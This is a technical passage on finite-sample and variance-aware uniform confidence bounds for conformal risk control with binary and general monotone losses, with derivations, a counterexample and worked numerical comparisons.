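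The proof gives every interval a weight and multiplies it by the exponential of λ times an upper limit on the accumulated error in that interval. When an interval splits, each part receives half of its weight, apart from correction factors that keep the expected total from growing. The sum over all intervals is then a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies, as in the betting bound. No single term can exceed the sum, so solving for the error in one interval adds ln 2 to ln(1/δ) for each split, or N · ln 2 in total. The method also adds up to N/n to the margin, because an observation that splits an interval counts as an error for some thresholds in it and not for others.

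For independent data with 50 scores on one side of the threshold and 950 on the other, the expected number of splits is about 12. These splits add 8.3 to the 3.7 that a two-sided bound at a single threshold needs. A second version of the band adapts to the variance by using the exact exponential moment of a binary variable instead of Hoeffding's upper bound on it. With 12 splits and λ = 0.6 chosen in advance, its certified level in the running example is about 0.10. Combining several values of λ, so that the band also works at other sample sizes, raises the level to about 0.106. Both levels are well below Howard and Ramdas's 0.135.

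Hultberg and colleagues do not assume independence. Each observation may depend on the past in any way, and their band then covers the average of the conditional risks up to the present. For independent data its width shrinks at the rate √(ln n/n), slightly slower than the first Howard–Ramdas band, so with enough data the Howard–Ramdas band becomes narrower in the middle of the curve. Whether arbitrary dependence makes this slower rate necessary is an open question. Hultberg and colleagues' band becomes useless if every new score falls into the interval around the threshold, because N then equals n and the bound exceeds 1. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable for arbitrary dependent data, because the empirical distribution function need not approach its target at every threshold. Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini use betting to obtain a band for independent data that is also anytime-valid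 and variance-adaptive, and their band is not limited to binary losses.

### When the examples are fixed

The binary variance L(t)(1 − L(t)) applies when the calibration points are drawn at random from a population. The variance can be much smaller if the examples are fixed. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers a language model that attempts each problem in a benchmark many times, with every answer either right or wrong. Each problem contributes 0 or 1 to the share of problems that the model solves at least k times, but the probability of contributing 1 differs between problems.

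If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, the share it solves is exactly 1/2 in every repetition. A formula for random draws would assign each problem a variance of 1/4, although the true variance is zero. Real benchmarks can come close to this. For a distribution that Ye fitted to published data with 128 attempts per problem, the median over k of the true variance was about 6% of what the formula gives.

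Ye's method tests each candidate distribution of success probabilities with a Bernstein margin based on the variance that candidate implies. A union bound covers a list of values of k fixed in advance. The guarantee holds for any number of problems and attempts, whereas the DKW and Berk–Jones bands have not been proved valid in this setting. In simulations with 128 attempts, the intervals' median width was 0.60 times that of a method that estimates the variance first. On real data with up to 128 attempts, the intervals were wider than AMARI's, whose guarantee is only asymptotic and covers one quantity at a time.

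The gain does not carry over to risk control, where the calibration points represent future examples and the differences between them contribute to the error. When Ye widened the intervals to cover new problems drawn from the same population, they were 1.08 to 1.38 times as wide as the best bands designed for random draws.

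## What is proved for general bounded losses if the variance is ignored?

The DKW and Berk–Jones bands rely on the fact that a binary loss changes only once, from 1 to 0, as the threshold rises. The share of true labels missed can change several times. If a photograph shows five objects, the share falls by 0.2 whenever one of them joins the list, so it takes five numbers to describe the loss instead of one. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a uniform bound of almost the same width holds anyway. For any monotone loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

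L(t) ≤ empirical risk + √( ln(e/δ) / (2n) ) for all t simultaneously,

where e is about 2.718. The only change from the DKW inequality is that ln(e/δ), which equals ln(1/δ) + 1, replaces ln(1/δ). In the running example the margin is 0.045, so the certified level is 0.095. Hoeffding's inequality has a margin of 0.039 at a single threshold, and getting the uniform margin down to that width takes about 1,330 calibration points instead of 1,000. This is a low price for covering every threshold, since a union bound over just three thresholds would cost more.

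### Drawing one threshold per photograph

The proof replaces each loss with a random binary loss that has the same average, and then applies the DKW inequality to the binary losses.

1. Take one photograph and follow its loss as t rises. The loss falls from 1 to 0, as the probability that a random number is at least t would. (If a loss starts below 1 or ends above 0, we can extend the range of thresholds until it doesn't.) So we can draw a random threshold T for this photograph such that the probability of T ≥ t equals the loss at t. For the share of labels missed, this means picking one of the true labels at random and letting T be the threshold above which it joins the list.

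2. Define a binary loss that is 1 if T ≥ t and 0 otherwise. In the example, it is 1 if the list misses the label we picked. Its risk is L(t), the same as that of the original loss. Let V\* be √n times the largest amount, over all thresholds, by which the binary empirical risk falls short of L(t). By the DKW inequality, P(V\* > x) ≤ exp(−2x²).

3. Keep the photographs fixed and average over the random choice of labels. The binary empirical risk averages out to the real one, so at each threshold the real shortfall is the average of the binary shortfalls. Let V be √n times the largest real shortfall. The largest of several averages is never more than the average of the largest values, so V is at most the average of V\* given the photographs.

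4. This does not imply that V exceeds every x less often than V\* does. If V\* is 0 or 2 with equal probability, V could always be 1, and would then exceed 0.9 every time while V\* does so only half of the time. What follows is a weaker relation, the increasing convex order: E[φ(V)] ≤ E[φ(V\*)] for every convex function φ that never decreases.

5. To get back to probabilities, choose a number r below x and let φ(v) be the amount by which v exceeds r, or 0 if it doesn't. Markov's inequality and step 4 give

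   P(V > x) ≤ E[φ(V)] / (x − r) ≤ E[φ(V\*)] / (x − r).

E[φ(V\*)] is the area under the tail probability of V\* beyond r, which is at most the area under exp(−2y²) over the same range. Since −2y² lies below its tangent at y = x, that second area is at most exp(−2x²) · exp(4x(x − r)) / (4x). With r = x − 1/(4x), the whole bound becomes e · exp(−2x²). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin.

The paper derives the last step from a general lemma about log-concave tails. Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004) uses the same lemma to compare bounded variables with binary ones, which is why the factor e also appears in Bentkus's inequality for a single threshold.

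*U-Calibration* (2023) had already used random thresholds for a similar purpose, in forecasting for decision-makers whose aims the forecaster doesn't know. Its result allows each loss curve to come from a different distribution. But it bounds only the expected largest gap, by C/√n with an unspecified constant C, so it can't be used to certify anything at a given δ.

### Is the factor e necessary?

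The factor, which comes entirely from step 5, is probably unnecessary. It is not needed for binary losses, or for any bounded loss at a single threshold, where Hoeffding's inequality applies. No later paper appears to have removed it for general monotone losses. Reeve's short proof of the DKW inequality does not extend to them, because it uses the fact that, given the number of errors at one threshold, the number at a more cautious threshold has a binomial distribution.

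A different last step, which is not in the paper, reduces the factor to 2 and adds 1/n to the margin. Suppose that the real empirical risk is more than ε below L(t) at some threshold, and keep the photographs fixed. The number of binary errors at that threshold is a sum of independent variables that are each 0 or 1, and the median of such a sum is always within 1 of its mean. So with probability at least 1/2, the binary empirical risk is at most 1/n above the real one, which puts it more than ε − 1/n below L(t). Large binary shortfalls are therefore at least half as common as large real ones, and the DKW inequality gives a margin of

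√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) + 1/n.

In the running example this is 0.0439 instead of 0.0447, a difference too small to justify the extra work. But the argument also works for other uniform bounds on binary losses, as long as the upper limit depends only on the empirical risk and increases with it. The user replaces δ with δ/2 and adds 1/n to the empirical risk before computing the limit. With the Berk–Jones band, this certifies roughly 0.08 for the general bounded system, compared with 0.095 from the bound of Nguyen and colleagues.

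### Binary losses as the worst case

Even 0.08 is far above the 0.055 that Bernstein's inequality gives for this system at a single threshold. The random choice of labels leaves the risk unchanged but adds variance:

variance of the binary loss = variance of the original loss + E[ loss · (1 − loss) ].

For the general bounded loss, which is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, the equation becomes 0.0475 = 0.0025 + 0.045. About 95% of the variance that the proof allows for comes from picking labels at random, which the real system never does. If the loss is binary, the last term is 0 and the proof adds no extra variance.

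Nguyen and colleagues show that the same holds for the whole curve when n is large. The gap between empirical and true risk, multiplied by √n, then behaves like a random Gaussian curve. For the binary loss, this curve has the same distribution as the original loss's curve plus independent Gaussian noise. Among all monotone losses with a given risk curve, the empirical risk therefore fluctuates most for a binary loss, and a bound derived by this comparison has to be wide enough to cover those fluctuations.

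Nguyen and colleagues call their bound "quite conservative" for practical problems because it ignores the variance. In the running example, its margin of 0.045 equals 28 standard deviations of the empirical risk for the general bounded loss and 6.5 for the binary loss.

As with the DKW inequality, the constant width is most unnecessarily wide at low risks. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in an appendix to *Learn then Test*. When the empirical risk is of order log n / n (about 0.007 for 1,000 points), an older inequality by Anthony and Shawe-Taylor gives an upper bound of the same order, while the DKW bound is of order 1/√n (about 0.03). They found that uniform bounds are typically much more conservative than testing thresholds one by one, though their tests require α to be fixed in advance.

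### Estimating the margin by resampling

The formula does not include the variance, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimate the margin from the data. Their method, risk resampling, is a form of the bootstrap, which treats the calibration sample as if it were the whole population.

1. Draw n points from the calibration sample with replacement, so that some photographs appear several times and others not at all.
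2. Compute the empirical risk of the new sample at every threshold, and record the largest amount by which it falls below the original empirical risk.
3. Repeat this many times. The margin is the value that the recorded amounts exceed in a share δ of the repetitions.

If all photographs have the same loss curve, every new sample gives that same curve and the margin is 0. The margin is also small when the curves differ only a little.

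A central limit theorem for the whole risk curve justifies the method. It holds because the losses are monotone. As t rises, the region under each photograph's loss curve can only shrink, so the regions are nested, and a nested family is simple enough for a standard theorem to apply. The central limit theorem implies that the resampled gaps have the same limiting distribution as the real gap, so for large n the margin is the smallest that any bound of constant width can have.

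The margin is still the same at every threshold, so the thresholds where the loss varies most determine it. Restricted risk resampling reduces this problem for users who would only consider thresholds with an empirical risk of at most r, say 0.1. The set of these thresholds depends on the data, and a margin that is valid for a fixed set may fail if resampling is restricted to a set chosen from the sample. The method therefore splits δ into a small part and a large part and proceeds in three steps.

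1. Use the small part to find a margin g that covers errors in both directions at all thresholds.
2. Take all thresholds with an empirical risk of at most r + 2g.
3. Use the large part to find a one-sided margin over this wider set.

The widening works because the wider set contains an intermediate set, the thresholds with a true risk of at most r + g, which does not depend on the empirical risk. If the margin g holds at every threshold, the intermediate set contains every threshold with an empirical risk of at most r. Every threshold in the intermediate set also has an empirical risk of at most r + 2g, so it belongs to the wider set.

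We can estimate the gain in the running example from the limiting Gaussian curve. We assume that the risk curve is continuous and that each photograph shows 19 objects with independent scores, which gives a variance of 0.0025 at a risk of 0.05. We set r = 0.1 and split δ = 0.05 into 0.005 and 0.045, the same proportions as in the paper's experiments. These calculations are not in the paper.

| Margin at n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 | Binary loss | General bounded loss (19 independent labels) | Valid at every n? |
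|---|---|---|---|
| DKW, or its monotone version | 0.039 | 0.045 | yes |
| Risk resampling | 0.039 | 0.009 | no |
| Restricted risk resampling | 0.027 | 0.005 | no |

For the binary loss, plain resampling gains nothing, because the DKW inequality is already exact in the limit. The restricted version gains little, because it matches the Berk–Jones band, which is valid at every sample size. For the general bounded loss, the restricted margin is about the same as the margin Bernstein's inequality gives at a single threshold when the variance is known. Independent scores are the most convenient case, though, and correlated scores would widen both resampling margins.

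The guarantee is only asymptotic, so no theorem bounds how far the failure probability can exceed δ at n = 1,000. If rare failures are absent from the calibration sample, resampling can't reproduce them, and the margin may be far too small.

Nguyen and colleagues also sketch a bootstrap bound whose width varies with the threshold, but they do not develop it. They point out that letting the user choose r is an advantage when the risk is easier to interpret than the threshold t.

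### How the methods performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested the three uniform bounds on simulated data and on MS-COCO, with δ = 0.1, 1,000 resamples and r = 0.1. For comparison, they included the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is valid only at one threshold fixed in advance. They measured how often each bound failed at any threshold, how often it failed at a threshold with an empirical risk of at most 0.1, and how its margin compared with the narrowest constant margin that would have worked.

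In the simulation, each example consists of five correlated normal variables, and the loss at t is the share of them that are at or below t. This loss rises with t instead of falling, which doesn't affect the theory. The correlation between the variables is −0.2, 0.2 or 0.6. Changing the correlation alters the variance but not the risk curve, so the simulation isolates the effect of the variance. At the threshold where the risk is 1/2, the variance is about 0.024, 0.076 and 0.132 for the three correlations, compared with 0.25 for a binary loss.

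In 20,000 runs per setting, the bound with the factor e was valid at all sample sizes but very conservative. Both resampling methods worked at moderate sample sizes. As expected, the betting bound failed too often when it had to hold at all thresholds. The bootstrap margin approached its target more slowly when the correlation was low, which is also when the variance is low and resampling could help most.

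The MS-COCO experiment used the same classifier and images as the paper's case study on choosing α from the data. It covered four losses: the share of true labels missed, the share of absent labels wrongly listed, the share of listed labels that are wrong, and the length of the list as a share of all 80 labels. The results were similar. The resampling methods were valid at moderate sample sizes, and the bound with the factor e was, in the paper's words, "extremely conservative". At larger n the measured failure rates became less reliable, because the experiment used the average loss over some 30,000 held-out images in place of the true risk.

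With n = 500 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives that bound a margin of 0.057, so a user who wants to certify that the system misses at most 10% of true labels needs an empirical rate of 4.3% or lower. When the simulated user balanced two risks, restricted resampling gave tighter certificates than plain resampling and came close to the betting bound. On this dataset the asymptotic guarantee was good enough, and the exact one was too wide to be of much use. That result offers little assurance to a user who needs a proof for the actual sample size, because the bootstrap may converge more slowly on other data.

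### Losses that are not quite monotone

One of the four losses, the share of listed labels that are wrong, can rise or fall as the list grows. Nguyen and colleagues replace such a loss with its running maximum, the highest value it takes at any threshold up to t. The running maximum is monotone and never below the original loss, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the original risk.

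The bound is loose if individual losses rise and fall while their average is nearly monotone. Averaging the losses over batches of k examples before taking the running maximum reduces this looseness, but it leaves only n/k batches, so the margin grows. With k = 5 in the running example, the margin of the bound with the factor e grows from 0.045 to 0.10. A batch average varies less than a single loss, but only the resampling methods can use this lower variance.

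Other risks are combinations of monotone ones. In selective prediction, the error rate among answered requests is the share of all requests answered wrongly divided by the share answered. Both shares fall as the system becomes more cautious, but their ratio may not. The user can bound the ratio by dividing an upper bound on the share answered wrongly by a lower bound on the share answered, with δ/2 for each bound. Suppose a system answers 80% of 1,000 calibration requests and gets 4% of all requests wrong, so that 5% of its answers are wrong. The DKW inequality applies because both losses are binary, and its margin is 0.043. The certified error rate is then (0.04 + 0.043)/(0.80 − 0.043), or about 0.11, which is more than twice the observed rate.

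### The open question

Nguyen and colleagues compare their inequality to Hoeffding's and their bootstrap to the central limit theorem. They ask whether Bernstein's inequality also has an analogue, "a tight, variance-aware, finite-sample bound". They note that Bartl and Mendelson had recently proved one for binary losses, and leave the general case to future work. Later work, including the variance-adaptive betting band of Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini, has at least partly answered the question.

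Drawing random thresholds cannot settle the question, however good the binary bound is, because the draw increases the variance before any inequality is applied. In the running example, the variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.0475. A bound that benefits from the smaller variance has to work with the original loss curves, each of which may fall in many small steps.

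## Why does the binary result not carry over to general bounded losses?

Bartl and Mendelson work directly with the loss curves. With some changes, their proof also works for curves that fall in several steps, but the variance in the result becomes L(t)(1 − L(t)), the variance a binary loss would have. No proof can replace this with the true variance and keep the log log n dependence, because such a bound is false for some monotone losses.

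### Ten objects, one of them in doubt

For example, suppose every photograph shows ten objects, and the system drops them from its list in a fixed order as the user lowers the threshold. The threshold has ten settings, numbered from 1 (the most cautious) to 10. At setting j, the system misses objects 1 to j − 1 in every photograph and finds every object after j. It misses object j with probability 1/2, independently for each photograph and each setting.

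The share missed at setting j is therefore (j − 1)/10 or j/10 with equal probability. At setting 1 it is 0 or 0.1, which is the general bounded loss of the running example, with a risk of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0025. The risk rises by 0.1 with each setting, reaching 0.95 at setting 10, while the variance stays at 0.0025.

At some threshold between settings j and j + 1, the system misses object j in every photograph and object j + 1 in none. The loss there is always j/10, so its variance is 0. As the user moves through the settings, the variance rises to 0.0025 and falls back to 0 ten times.

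### Which steps need a binary loss

The proof for binary losses divides the risk curve into slices of similar variance. After symmetrisation, it bounds the average error in each slice using a random walk. Talagrand's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound for each slice, and a union bound combines the slices.

Symmetrisation, Talagrand's inequality and the union bound all carry over to general bounded losses. Symmetrisation only needs the loss to be bounded. Talagrand's inequality only needs the losses to lie between 0 and 1, and its middle term depends on the true variance if we first subtract L(t) from each loss. The union bound only needs a small number of slices.

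One obstacle is that the proof groups thresholds with similar variance into slices, and each slice has to be an interval because the proof compares every threshold in it with the least cautious one. This holds for a binary loss with risk below 1/2, because the variance falls whenever the risk falls. It can fail for a general bounded loss. In the ten-object example, the thresholds with variance near 0.0025 form ten separate pieces, spread over risks from 0.05 to 0.95.

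The other obstacle is that the symmetrised sum no longer follows a simple random walk. For a binary loss, lowering t turns calibration points into errors one at a time, and each adds +1 or −1 to the sum. For a general loss, the sum is ε₁ℓ₁(t) + … + εₙℓₙ(t), where each weight ℓᵢ(t) can take any value between 0 and 1, and lowering t can increase many weights at once by different amounts.

### A version with the mean in place of the variance

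We can avoid both obstacles by defining the slices by risk and splitting each loss into binary losses. The following derivation does not come from a paper, but it uses only standard techniques.

1. Take the thresholds with risk between p/2 and p, for some p of at most 1/2. They form an interval because L(t) never rises with t. Risks above 1/2 need no separate proof, since the same argument applies to 1 minus the loss.

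2. Write the loss as an integral of indicators over all levels s between 0 and 1:

   ℓ(t) = ∫ 1{ℓ(t) > s} ds.

For example, a loss of 0.2 exceeds s for one fifth of the levels. At any fixed level, the indicator is a monotone binary loss, because once ℓ(t) falls to s or below, it stays there as t rises.

3. Symmetrise as before. The absolute value of an integral is at most the integral of the absolute values, so the largest symmetrised sum in the slice is at most the integral, over s, of the largest sum at level s.

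4. Each level now has its own random walk. Let N(s) be the number of calibration points whose loss exceeds s at the least cautious threshold in the slice. By Lévy's maximal inequality, the furthest distance of the walk from zero is on average at most 2√N(s).

5. Add up the levels. The integral of N(s) is the sum of the losses at the least cautious threshold, which is np or less on average. Because the square root is concave, the integral of 2√N(s) is on average at most 2√(np). The expected largest error in the slice is then at most 4√(p/n), exactly as for a binary loss.

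6. Apply Talagrand's inequality and the union bound. A loss between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so its mean square is at most p and the terms are no larger than in the binary proof.

The result has the same form as the binary theorem, possibly with different constants. For every Δ ≥ c₀ log log n / n, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−c₁Δn),

|empirical risk − L(t)| ≤ √( L(t)(1 − L(t)) · Δ ) at every t with L(t)(1 − L(t)) ≥ Δ.

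The random thresholds of Nguyen and colleagues give a shorter proof of the same bound. Large errors of the original loss are at most twice as common as large errors of the random binary loss, and the binary theorem limits how often the binary loss has large errors.

This bound improves on the constant-width bound, at least in its rate, because its margin narrows as the risk falls. But in the running example, L(t)(1 − L(t)) is 19 times the true variance, so the margin is about 4.4 times as wide as it would be with the true variance.

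Moving the integral outside the absolute value can also loosen the bound, because errors at different levels may cancel. Bartl and Mendelson point out a similar gap in their work on choosing among many scores. The error of a mean is the integral of the errors of the distribution function, and it can be much smaller than the largest of those errors. For normally distributed outputs and all directions within 1/√d of a given one, the largest error of a mean is of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions d, while the largest error of a distribution function is at least of order d^(1/4)/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

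### Slicing by the mean square

Part of the excess is avoidable. *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes* (Giné and Koltchinskii, 2006) combines slices with Talagrand's inequality for general families of functions between 0 and 1. For binary losses, it also uses Lévy's inequality and obtains the log log n rate. The slices can be defined by the standard deviation or by the square root of the mean. The expected error in a slice is bounded using the slice's envelope, which is the largest loss that each example has anywhere in the slice.

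For a monotone loss in an interval of thresholds, the envelope is the loss at the least cautious threshold. This suggests slicing by the mean square, E[ℓ(t)²], which never rises with t because the squared loss doesn't. Giné and Koltchinskii's theorem implies that the expected largest error in a slice is at most a constant times √(q/n), where q is the highest mean square in that slice. The theorem applies only to families of limited complexity, and Nguyen and colleagues show that a monotone family has a VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, of at most 2.

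The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the margin becomes a constant times √(E[ℓ(t)²]Δ), still at the log log n price. Neither paper states this consequence. Since

E[ℓ(t)²] = σ²(t) + L(t)²,

where σ²(t) is the true variance, the bound is close to variance-aware as long as the risk is no larger than the standard deviation. In the running example both are 0.05. The mean square is 0.005, only twice the variance, and the excess width falls from a factor of 4.4 to 1.4.

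At higher risks, the L(t)² term dominates. At setting 5 of the ten-object example, the risk is 0.45 and the mean square is 0.205, so the margin is nine times as wide as one based on the variance of 0.0025. Even if the loss doesn't vary at all, the margin is still proportional to the risk. A user who only wants low risks may tolerate this, but the constants are again unspecified.

### Why the true variance costs log n

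The ten-object example generalises to a family of losses that shows why the L(t)² term can't simply be dropped. This counterexample is not taken from the literature either. Choose a small variance v and let the loss at setting j be

f_j = (2j − 1)√v + √v · ε_j, for j = 1, 2, …, N,

where each ε_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently for every setting and every photograph. The number of settings is N = 1/(2√v), rounded down. With v = 0.0025 this gives the ten settings above.

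The loss is monotone in t. Its mean rises by 2√v from each setting j to the next, and the random signs can reduce that rise by at most 2√v, so the loss never falls as j increases. A larger j means a less cautious threshold, so the loss never rises with t. The loss also stays between 0 and 1, and its variance is v at every setting. The errors of the empirical risk at different settings are independent because each depends only on its own random signs.

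How large is the largest of them?

1. Divide the error at one setting by its standard deviation, √(v/n). The result is a sum of n random signs divided by √n.

2. In their proof that binary losses need the log log n term, Bartl and Mendelson use a lower limit on how often such a sum is large. It exceeds λ with probability at least a constant times exp(−λ²/2)/λ, for any λ between one constant and another constant times n^(1/6).

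3. For λ = √(ln N), this probability is at least a constant divided by √(N ln N).

4. There are N independent settings, so the expected number that exceed λ is at least a constant times √(N/ln N). This grows without limit as N increases, and the probability that at least one setting exceeds λ approaches 1.

The largest error is therefore at least √v · √(ln N / n) with high probability. Because the signs are symmetric, the same bound holds for errors where the empirical risk is too low, which are the ones that matter for a certificate.

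Now let the variance shrink with the sample size, as v = n^(−1/2). Then N is about n^(1/4)/2 and ln N is close to a quarter of ln n for large n. The largest error is of order

√v · √( log n / n ).

A theorem with the true variance and the log log n factor would bound the error by a constant times √v · √(log log n / n), with probability approaching 1. This bound fails for large enough n, whatever the constant. Requiring σ²(t) ≥ Δ doesn't help, because n^(−1/2) is far above log log n / n. Considering only low risks doesn't help either, because about a tenth of the settings have a risk below 0.1, and keeping only those reduces ln N by just a constant.

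A binary loss needs only log log n because its curve has about log n nearly independent errors. The counterexample has n^(1/4)/2 nearly independent errors, and the logarithm of that number is of order log n, so log log n is not enough for general bounded losses.

The integral argument fails because each setting depends on a different band of levels s. At setting 5 of the ten-object example, the loss always exceeds every level below 0.4 and never exceeds a level above 0.5, so all the randomness comes from the levels in between. At setting 6, it comes from the levels between 0.5 and 0.6. The binary theorem holds with high probability at each level, but with enough bands, one of them will have an unusually large error.

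### What monotonicity still prevents

Without monotonicity, the expected loss could exceed its target by much more. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* revisits an example in which the loss at each of m thresholds is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the loss at one final safe threshold is always 0. The user wants an expected loss of at most α and takes the first threshold whose empirical risk is low enough. The paper gives an exact formula for the resulting expected loss. For n = 100, α = 0.1 and p = 0.2, it is about 0.04 with 100 thresholds and 0.18 with 1,000, because more thresholds give more chances of a misleadingly low empirical risk.

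In that example, m can be arbitrarily large. A monotone loss, however, can fall by at most 1 in total. If the losses at several thresholds are independent, their ranges can't overlap, and a loss with variance v must have a range of at least 2√v. So at most 1/(2√v) thresholds can have independent losses, which is the number in the counterexample, and this number is large only when v is small.

Giné and Koltchinskii's results confirm that the penalty is at most log n. If nσ² is large enough, the expected largest error over thresholds with a standard deviation of at most σ is at most of order σ√(log(A/σ)/n), where A is a constant. The logarithm comes from comparing the envelope of this slice with σ. For a binary slice the two are of similar size, so the logarithm is a constant. In the counterexample the losses cover the whole range from 0 to 1 while σ is only √v, so the logarithm grows as v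 shrinks. Giné and Koltchinskii also have a matching lower bound for families with enough distinct members, and the counterexample is such a family once v is small.

The difference between log n and log log n matters less at ordinary sample sizes than one might expect from the theory. In the ten-object example with 1,000 calibration points, under a normal approximation, a margin of 2.57 standard deviations (0.0041) would cover all ten settings with 95% probability, compared with 1.64 (0.0026) for one setting. Bernstein's margin for a single threshold with a known variance is 0.0049, which is wide enough to cover all ten with a failure probability of about 1%. With v = n^(−1/2), even a trillion calibration points produce only 500 independent settings, which would require a margin of 3.7 standard deviations.

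Real loss curves are also unlikely to behave like this. A dark photograph tends to have a high loss at many neighbouring thresholds, so the errors at those thresholds are correlated. A bound for typical photographs could be narrower, but a certificate that holds for any distribution has to allow for the bad case.

### Random thresholds add the variance back

The random binary loss, which depends on one object per photograph, avoids log n, but at setting 5 of the ten-object example its variance is 0.2475 instead of 0.0025. The standard deviation is about ten times as large, which loosens the bound far more than avoiding log n tightens it.

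Drawing several objects per photograph and averaging would reduce the extra variance, but the average is no longer binary. Counting each draw as a separate calibration point doesn't help, because draws from the same photograph are not independent. As the number of draws grows, the average approaches the original loss, which the binary result doesn't cover.

### The variance is unknown at every threshold

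Even a theorem with the true variance and explicit constants would not be a certificate, because the user would still need an upper bound on σ²(t) that holds simultaneously at all thresholds.

Monotonicity gives a simple but loose upper bound on the variance. The variance is E[ℓ(t)²] − L(t)², and the squared loss is itself a monotone loss between 0 and 1. The uniform bound of Nguyen and colleagues therefore applies to both terms, from above for the mean square and from below for the risk. With half of δ for each, its margin is 0.048 in the running example. The upper limit on the mean square is 0.053 and the lower limit on the risk is nearly 0, so the upper limit on the variance is also about 0.053, which is 21 times the true variance and larger than the binary value of 0.0475. The margin does not shrink when the squared loss varies little, so this variance bound has the same weakness as the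 bound it was meant to improve.

Maurer and Pontil's inequality for the standard deviation does better. A union bound raises its upper limit from 0.136 for one threshold to 0.16 for ten and 0.19 for 500. With 500 thresholds, the upper limit on the variance is then 0.036, about three quarters of the binary value. Maurer and Pontil remark that a simplified form of their argument for infinite families also gives uniform bounds for the standard deviation.

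The error in the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so it adds only a term of order 1/n to the margin for the risk. This term becomes negligible with enough data, but at n = 1,000 it can be larger than the variance term.

Because the variance is not monotone, an upper limit on the variance at one threshold also gives no direct information about the variance at the next. In the ten-object example, a user who checked only the thresholds between the settings would see a variance of 0 every time. A user can avoid this problem by using the variance only at a grid of thresholds, then extending the resulting risk bounds to the thresholds in between, which is possible because the risk is monotone.

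## Which variance-aware uniform bounds exist for general bounded losses?

At least three constructions work with the original loss curves, hold at every threshold, and narrow when the sample variance is small. All three include a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds or of the sample size, but their constants differ greatly. For the general bounded loss in the running example, their margins range from about 0.01 to 0.33, compared with 0.045 for the constant-width bound of Nguyen and colleagues, which ignores the variance.

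### A grid of thresholds fixed in advance

The simplest construction combines tools that already exist. The user chooses m thresholds before looking at the calibration data and applies the pointwise empirical Bernstein bound at each of them, with failure probability δ/m. Maurer and Pontil state the result as a corollary for any finite family of losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold t on the grid satisfies

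L(t) ≤ empirical risk + √( 2s²(t) ln(2m/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2m/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s²(t) is the sample variance of the loss at t. With 100 thresholds, the margin in the running example is 0.026, so the certified level is 0.076. Three quarters of the margin comes from the last term, which covers the uncertainty about the variance and doesn't shrink when the variance is small.

As before, monotonicity lets the user certify the bound computed at a grid point t₁ for any threshold t between t₁ and the next grid point. This bound exceeds the empirical risk at t by the margin at t₁ plus the drop in empirical risk from t₁ to t, and the user can compute that drop from the calibration data.

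For thresholds on the grid, the argument doesn't need monotonicity. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* applies it without that assumption, using the largest standard deviation on the grid in place of each threshold's own. For 200 thresholds and a largest standard deviation of 0.1, its margin is 0.034 at n = 1,000, 0.010 at n = 5,000 and 0.004 at n = 20,000. The lemma covers errors in both directions, so the logarithm should be ln(3m/δ) instead of ln(2m/δ), though this correction hardly changes the numbers. The factor is 3 because, at each threshold, the average can be too high, the average can be too low, or the variance estimate can be too small.

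### How fine should the grid be?

A finer grid reduces the drop in risk between neighbouring thresholds, while the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds. Suppose the risk falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the range of thresholds, and the variance stays at 0.0025. With 100 evenly spaced thresholds, the drop is 0.01 and the margin is 0.026, so the certified level is at most 0.036 above the empirical risk. With 400 thresholds, the drop falls to 0.0025 and the margin rises to 0.030, for a total of 0.032. The total is nearly the same for any grid of 200 to 1,000 thresholds.

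Real risk curves are seldom this even, but the user can place the grid using other data, for example at the thresholds where the risk on a separate validation set is 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The guarantee only requires that the grid not depend on the calibration sample, so it holds however badly the validation set represents future examples. A user who will never accept a risk above 0.1 can put all the grid points at thresholds with risk up to 0.1 and report a bound of 1 for the less cautious thresholds below the grid. With 20 grid points at steps of 0.005 in the risk, the total in the running example is 0.026. If the system has only a few settings, as in the example with ten objects, the grid can contain all of them and there are no gaps.

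### A better inequality on the same grid

Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the variance, so a pointwise bound that handles this uncertainty better, such as the betting bound, should help considerably. To rule out a candidate risk on a grid of 100 thresholds, the user needs the gambler's wealth at that risk to reach 100/δ, or 2,000, instead of the 1/δ, or 20, needed at a single threshold. The following figures use the betting rule of Bates and colleagues and a loss of 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, and they do not come from a paper.

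With 100 thresholds, the betting margin is about 0.009, roughly a third of the empirical Bernstein margin on the same grid. With 1,000 thresholds it is about 0.011, or about 0.012 after adding the drop in risk between neighbouring thresholds, assuming the risk falls evenly across the grid. The betting margin at a single threshold is about 0.004, so covering the whole risk curve adds less than one percentage point.

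This combination uses only the betting bound and the union bound. It is valid at every sample size, and in the running example its total margin is about a quarter of the constant-width margin. Its main inconveniences are that the bound must be computed at every grid point and that the result depends on the order of the calibration points.

### What the union bound costs in practice

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* compared two ways of applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to a grid of 100 thresholds on real data, though only for binary losses. One tests the thresholds in order, which requires a fixed α, and the other uses a union bound.

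On the MASSIVE dataset, with 549 calibration points and δ = 0.1, the system could answer 67.3% of requests at α = 0.05 with ordered testing and only 6.0% with the union bound. At α = 0.10, the shares were 94.0% and 79.6%. The gap at α = 0.05 is so large because the last term in the paper's version of the inequality, 3 ln(3m/δ)/n, is already 0.044 here, which leaves almost no room for errors.

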